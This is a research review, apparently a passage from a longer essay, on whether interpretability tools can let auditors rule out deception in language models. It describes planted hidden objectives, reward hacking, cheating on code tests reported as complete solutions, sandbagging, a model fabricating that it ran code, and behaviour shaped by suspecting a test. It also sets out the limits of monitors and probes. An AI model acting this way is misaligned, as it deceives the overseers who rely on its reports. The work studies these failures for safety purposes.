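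Some researchers think interpretability should start with a concrete safety problem instead of aiming for a complete list or a small library. Neel Nanda and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team argue for this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They say researchers should choose a task that shows whether they are making progress on the problem, then try the simplest method that might work. Researchers should judge an explanation by whether it improves the result.

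The team had reached this position partly because of its own disappointing results. Earlier in 2025, it had tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests. Simple linear probes did better, especially on kinds of prompts missing from the training data, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

An experiment with VPD shows how hard this standard can be to meet. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its output direction by hand so that the model would predict the surprised face, ":o". They compared this edit with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. With 947 examples, LoRA made the change with fewer side effects than the manual edit. With only ten, LoRA had fewer side effects on the text around emoticons but more elsewhere.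 Even though Bushnaq and colleagues had picked a task that suited VPD, anyone with plenty of examples would have had little practical reason to use the decomposition.

People who want complete understanding for the reasons Gao gives see success on today's tasks as the wrong test, because nobody can choose a task that measures progress on a danger nobody has thought of. Bushnaq and colleagues also want to do more than detect problems or fix them one by one. They hope that understanding how weights implement algorithms will eventually let people design networks with the qualities they want. By that argument, a hand edit that performs worse than fine-tuning can still be progress, because the researchers knew which part to change and why the change would work.

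The two sides could use some of the same tools. Targeted decomposition lets a researcher describe one behaviour and leave the rest of the model in the catch-all. This suits a pragmatic project, but Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge a risk. Networks sometimes have more than one mechanism for a task, like the backup heads that take over when GPT-2's name mover heads are disabled. A targeted decomposition might find one mechanism and leave its backup in the catch-all, where a researcher who wanted to remove the behaviour wouldn't know to look for it.

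## What does each view let an auditor conclude about deception?

An overlooked backup mechanism is especially worrying when the behaviour is deception, because a deceptive model may give no outward sign that the mechanism remains. An audit investigates whether a model has a hidden goal or disposition, such as one to deceive. If auditors find a deceptive mechanism and show that it affects what the model writes, they can conclude that the model has such a disposition. If they find nothing, they need a reason to believe that there was nothing to find, and the enumeration view and the primitives view offer different reasons.

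### Deceiving and knowing about deception

Deceptive cognition is internal computation that serves to mislead someone. Any capable model is likely to represent deceit, but that alone is not deceptive cognition. In the discussion of *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) says he thinks it is probably impossible, and not even desirable, to build a model that can't imitate a deceptive person. He instead wants to know whether auditors could detect a model that is actively scheming against its operators.

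Lies are easier to define than deception in general. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and defines the model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when it is not under pressure to lie. This definition separates lies from honest mistakes, but it doesn't cover true statements chosen to mislead or deliberate omissions of important facts.

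Even with a clear definition of deception, good examples are hard to get. Researchers often fine-tune models to lie so they can test detectors on them, but Al Zami and colleagues cite work showing that many such models don't hold the belief they deny. A detector may therefore fail on these models because they aren't lying.

To conclude that a model is deceptive, an auditor needs to know what the model internally represents as true and whether it generated its output to make someone believe otherwise. An active "deception" latent is not enough to show either.

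### What each view promises

On the enumeration view, an auditor who checked every entry in a complete catalogue of the model's parts and found no deceptive mechanism could conclude that the model has none.

On the primitives view, the auditor starts with a library of known operations. One entry might be "predict what the listener will believe, then choose a statement that leaves them with a false belief". The auditor looks for that operation anywhere in the model. If it seems to be there, the auditor can switch it off and see whether the deception stops. The auditor can then conclude that a known mechanism is present or absent in this model.

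"Absent" is a limited finding, however good the test. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model deceives by a mechanism in the library, a 10% chance that it deceives by some other mechanism, and an 80% chance that it doesn't deceive at all. The test detects a known mechanism 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model is deceptive falls from 20% to

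$$\frac{0.1\times 0.1 + 0.1}{0.1\times 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 12\%$$

A perfect test would lower the risk only to 11%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from mechanisms that the library doesn't include. To lower it further, the auditor needs a larger library or a reason to think that models have few ways to deceive.

Nobody has a complete catalogue of a language model's parts or a tested library of deceptive operations, so what auditors can conclude depends on how far their catalogue or library falls short and what they miss as a result.

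### Thirty-four thousand entries to review

A long list of parts would take auditors a lot of work to review. The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, so if an automatic search flagged 0.1% of them as possibly related to deception, auditors would have 34,000 to review. At ten minutes each, that is about 5,700 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Ten minutes might be enough to read some examples and check a label, but not to work out which parts of the model use the latent and how.

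AI systems could review the 34,000 latents much faster, but they would still depend on the search that produced them. That search would miss any latent whose label was misleading because of absorption.

The list is also far from complete. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The list would then cover about 3% of them. A full list would take much longer to review, since 0.1% of a billion is a million.

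Sparse autoencoders tend to leave out rare features. A disposition to deceive in one unusual situation would seldom be active on ordinary text, so its features could be among those left out.

Auditors can't use the usual quality scores to measure how many features a sparse autoencoder has missed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but their true features are unknown, so an auditor would see only the variance explained.

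An auditor who only wants to find a hidden behaviour doesn't need a complete list of the network's parts, since a single latent can lead them to it even if 97% of the list is missing.

### Deception made from ordinary parts

Suppose someone is selling a used car and believes that it has a 30% chance of breaking down within a year. For each thing $s$ that the seller could say, the seller can predict the buyer's resulting estimate, $b(s)$. An honest seller chooses the statement that minimises

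$$\lvert b(s) - 0.30\rvert$$

and a dishonest one chooses the statement that minimises

$$\lvert b(s) - 0.05\rvert$$

An honest car seller and a dishonest one both need a belief about the car, a model of the buyer, a goal and a way to plan what to say, so a list of these parts would be the same for both. The sellers differ only in what they want the buyer to believe. The honest one wants the buyer to share the seller's own belief about the car, and the dishonest one wants the buyer to believe whatever will sell it.

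A language model that teaches well probably has parts similar to those of a deceptive one. It has to keep track of what a student believes, work towards a goal and plan an explanation. An auditor could therefore review every feature separately, find a legitimate use for each one, and miss the deception. A participant in the discussion of Nanda's essay raises this problem even for someone who understands 99.9% of a model, and worries about "what may emerge from combining many things that individually make sense".

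A complete catalogue of a network's parts would also include their connections, but the auditor would still have to recognise which connections amount to deception. A library of primitives can direct the auditor to the combination that amounts to deception, but only if it has an entry for that combination. Without one, the auditor will find planning and a model of the listener, which every capable network has, and learn nothing about deception from them.

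A causal intervention could sometimes reveal the combination without a full account of its parts. If the auditor changed the seller's belief from 30% to 60%, an honest seller would say something different, while the dishonest one would keep aiming for 5%. To do this in a language model, the auditor would have to find the model's belief and its estimate of the listener's belief, which is much less work than listing all the model's parts. But the auditor would also have to think to test the model's claims about cars.

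### Looking at what the library can't explain

A library might also help auditors find mechanisms that nobody has described, even if it covers only ordinary operations. They could use it to explain as much of the model's computation as possible on each input, then examine the inputs where an unusually large part remains unexplained.

Unusual cases would stand out only if the leftover part were small and steady on ordinary text. Today's tools are far from this. Sparse autoencoders' reconstruction error is large enough to affect a model's predictions, and no one has found a library that covers most of what a language model does. One participant in the discussion of Nanda's essay estimates that existing explanations account for roughly 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model that they try to explain.

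False alarms would be a problem too. If a model gives a million responses a day and 1% of them leave a large remainder, auditors would have 10,000 to review daily. Most would probably involve rare but harmless skills, such as reading an unfamiliar alphabet.

This method would also miss the dishonest car seller, who uses only familiar operations and so leaves no remainder. To catch the seller, auditors would need a record of which operations normally occur together and in what circumstances. For example, another participant in the discussion says that a model writing a cake recipe shouldn't be using concepts from advanced bioengineering, even if the auditors fully understand each concept.

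A bolder proposal from the same discussion is to run only the part of the model that people understand. If that part makes up 99.9% of the model, developers could leave out the other 0.1%, along with any deception in it. One reply is that the part people think they understand could contain more than they realise, for example in the exact strengths of its latents. Removing the rest can also make the model noticeably worse, as it did when Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents marked as important.

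### Audits of models with planted secrets

To test auditing methods, researchers plant a secret in a model and see whether other people can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. They gave it to four teams who didn't know what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective. Amodei says some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

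Sparse autoencoders helped in this audit because investigators could look for latents that were active when the model behaved oddly and use their labels to form a hypothesis. But an ordinary search of the training data by meaning also worked well, so the audit doesn't show that finding the objective required a sparse autoencoder. The successful teams used a partial list of latents as an index. They didn't need a complete list or identify the objective by matching it to a known operation, so their method requires neither the enumeration view nor the primitives view.

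Results from one model are hard to generalise, and people can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B and used an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit them. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some withheld information from users who might harm animals, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some cheated on impossible programming problems and presented the results as complete solutions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

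The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each model and tool. These are some of the overall results:

| Tools available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuing raw text | 58.0% |
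| Chat and writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and forcing the first words of a reply | 51.6% |
| Chat and a vector meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. In each case, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned the answers to the investigator. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone. The honesty vector did harm because it often made models falsely admit to misbehaviour, and the investigator wasted time following up.

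Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped a lot in one case, where the hidden behaviour was scepticism towards particular laws regulating AI. With chat alone, the investigator found this bias in one of 16 runs on one version of the model. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, questioned the model about policy, and found the bias in eight runs. With other tools, it found the bias in 14 or 15 runs on the same model.

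In another case the list contained a good clue, but the investigator didn't use it. For the model that cheated at programming, the autoencoder showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking whether the model's solutions worked only on the test cases. A longer list wouldn't have helped, though a more capable investigator might have.

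None of the tools that read a model's internals helped with a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The sparse autoencoder tool read activations from 50 generic prompts, so the favouritism may never have been active. A complete list of features is appealing because an auditor wouldn't have to guess the right input. But researchers usually learn which latents matter by running the model on inputs, so they still have to choose the right ones.

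Sheshadri and colleagues caution that hidden behaviours may be easier to find in models with narrow extra training than in models where they develop on their own. Chatting with a model also isn't always enough to find them. In another auditing game they cite, people without access to the models' internals failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

The benchmark also can't test whether an investigator correctly concludes that a model has no hidden behaviour, because all 56 models have one. A high score would show that a method is good at finding the kinds of secret that researchers plant, but not how much to trust the method when it finds nothing.

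### Do simple probes work better?

An auditor who already knows what to look for can train a linear probe on labelled examples instead of searching a list. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods on harmful requests rather than deception. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some with new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals). Some harmless test prompts looked harmful but asked the model only to repeat the text in capitals or list synonyms.

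The researchers measured each detector by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

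The problem arose partly because the autoencoder had lost information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored about 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations. The concept of harmful intent might also be a mixture of many features, in which case even a perfect list of features would have no single entry for it.

The comparison was a little unfair to sparse autoencoders because they had helped to clean the data. In an early version of the dataset, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the researchers noticed this because a latent for question marks separated the two groups of prompts very well. A linear probe would probably have learned the same shortcut. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well.

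Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found that linear probes detected deception better than probes built from latents. They argue that detecting a deceptive model may not require all of its "true features", because a good approximation could be enough. This is an argument against needing the enumeration view to detect deception, but it doesn't directly support the primitives view, since a probe can work without anyone knowing what operation produced the signal.

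A probe can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds auditors would use. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. These false-alarm limits apply to single turns, so a long honest run has many chances to set off an alarm.

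The test also shows how easily an auditor using a probe can mistake a representation of deception for the act of deceiving. Google's Gemini produced the runs, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which read the same text afterwards and wasn't deceiving anyone. The probe must therefore have found GLM's representation of something in the text. This may be useful for monitoring, but it isn't evidence about the computation that produced the lie.

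### When a lie and the truth use the same words

Al Zami and colleagues tested detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. In its hardest part, researchers ask a model whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, and the model says no even though it has been shown to know. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked the answers well but caught none of the lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

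Almost all the lies, 125 of 139 for Llama, were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without looking inside the model, gave an AUROC of 0.916. A detector can therefore appear to detect lies when it is only detecting the phrase "I do not know". To rule this out, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers. All 190 replies were the same sentence, "I do not know the answer."

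The researchers first tried directions based on role-play. They had each model play deceptive and honest characters, averaged its activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. When lies and honest denials used the same words, the main role-play directions did no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen. In Gemma, they only reached the edge of the range of results from random directions, and in Mistral, one direction clearly exceeded that range.

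They then tried to measure knowledge itself, using 60 questions that the models could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denials into the model's replies to both sets and took the difference between the average activations:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{know}} \propto \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{known}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{unknowable}}$$

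This direction separated lies from identically worded honest answers in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. The wording therefore couldn't have produced the separation.

The experiment shows on a small scale how a lie can consist of ordinary parts. Knowing an answer and denying knowledge are each harmless, but doing both at once can be a lie, so an auditor can't find the lie by looking for either part alone. The method also detects only part of what makes the denial deceptive, because the researchers wrote the denials used to build the direction and the model hadn't chosen to mislead anyone.

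Combining the directions for knowledge and role-play didn't give a reliable lie detector. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, the best of the six detectors they compared caught no more than 47% of the lies in any model. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, a detector with that 47% rate would catch 47 of the 100 lies in 100,000 answers and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one in 22 flagged answers would be a lie.

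A probe could still be useful as a quick first check before a slower review. But if it doesn't flag a model, the auditor can conclude only that the model probably isn't showing the kind of signal the probe learned from its training examples.

### What developers look for before release

Anthropic now uses interpretability in the safety assessments it publishes with its models. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used a small part of a long list of sparse autoencoder latents. According to *Section 4b* of an online summary of that model's system card, an automatic process sampled transcripts during training and flagged some of them using latents for concepts such as reward hacking and deception. According to *Section 4a*, representations of concealment and strategic manipulation were active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of this.

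By September, the company was also using a tool that works without a list. This tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes an activation in ordinary English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports an assessment in which an investigator based on Claude read these descriptions alongside transcripts, looking for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote.

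In one case, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and compared two strategies. It had no way to run code, but it wrote that one strategy won decisively "in my runs". At those words, the tool's descriptions included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". The transcript alone shows that the claim was false. The descriptions add evidence that the model represented it as false, which would make it a lie rather than a mistake.

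The strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the descriptions. Some of them describe the passage itself, as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary", and a model might represent someone else's text the same way when reading it. The investigator also found cases in which the model left out a caveat it considered important, or acted as if the user had approved something when they hadn't. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated significant misalignment.

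The investigator mostly examined transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged as concerning. This is a sensible way to find out why a model misbehaved, but it is poorly suited to finding deception that leaves no trace in the model's behaviour, which is the kind that makes people want to look inside a model.

For the next version, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic scored whether the model internally treated a situation as a test and let this affect its actions. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means the descriptions connect this awareness to a particular choice. The model reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The essay mainly criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such estimates, readers can't tell whether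 the model would have behaved worse if it hadn't suspected a test.

These assessments don't depend on either view. The latents used to monitor training were a few chosen entries from an incomplete list, and the English descriptions don't divide the model into a fixed set of parts or operations. Both methods can provide evidence that something is present, but neither would let Anthropic conclude that the model has no deceptive mechanism.

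### Can interpretability provide a guarantee?

Amodei hopes for more than this. His long-term aim is a "brain scan" with a high probability of detecting problems such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. He compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which might be worth doing but can't be relied on. In 2025 he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years.

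Even with a high probability of detecting problems, the scan Amodei describes could miss some, so it would not prove that no deceptive mechanism exists, as the enumeration view requires. He also acknowledges that even if researchers knew all of a model's concepts and circuits, they would still have to work out how to use that knowledge to reduce risk. He offers the audit by competing teams as a first step.

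Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. He now thinks that no current approach will provide them for systems much more intelligent than people. He accepts the argument that a deceptive model's internal processes would be harder to fake than its answers. But he objects that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, whose tools also miss things and can't be checked against a known right answer.

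Nanda's strongest point is that an auditor who has found no deception circuit can't tell whether there is none or the search missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule deception out. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned. He also guesses, though he isn't sure, that important abilities such as deception belong to the cleaner, more understandable part of a model rather than to its long tail of odd rules. If he is right, a library of the main operations might be more useful to an auditor than its coverage suggests.

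In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" and called for a range of methods that each add some confidence. But when a participant in the discussion of his essay asked about probes that had detected strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy, he replied that he would be shocked if they could give more than 99% confidence on new situations and new generations of models. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and doesn't expect anything else to either.

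The two men disagree less than the title of Nanda's essay suggests. Amodei aims to detect most problems, while Nanda doubts that anyone can be nearly certain of detecting the worst one. Better probes and audits could achieve Amodei's aim without resolving Nanda's doubt. The results from 2026 are some way from even Amodei's more modest goal, since the best tools in the AuditBench study didn't use the models' internals and the lie detectors missed more than half of the lies at a strict threshold.

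Developers still have to decide whether to release their models, and they argue for safety without a complete catalogue of the models' parts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models. It supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, the current models' training, and the results of the alignment assessment. Each of these concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The overall claim depends on how well the four kinds of evidence support it together, because none of them comes from a search through every mechanism in the model.
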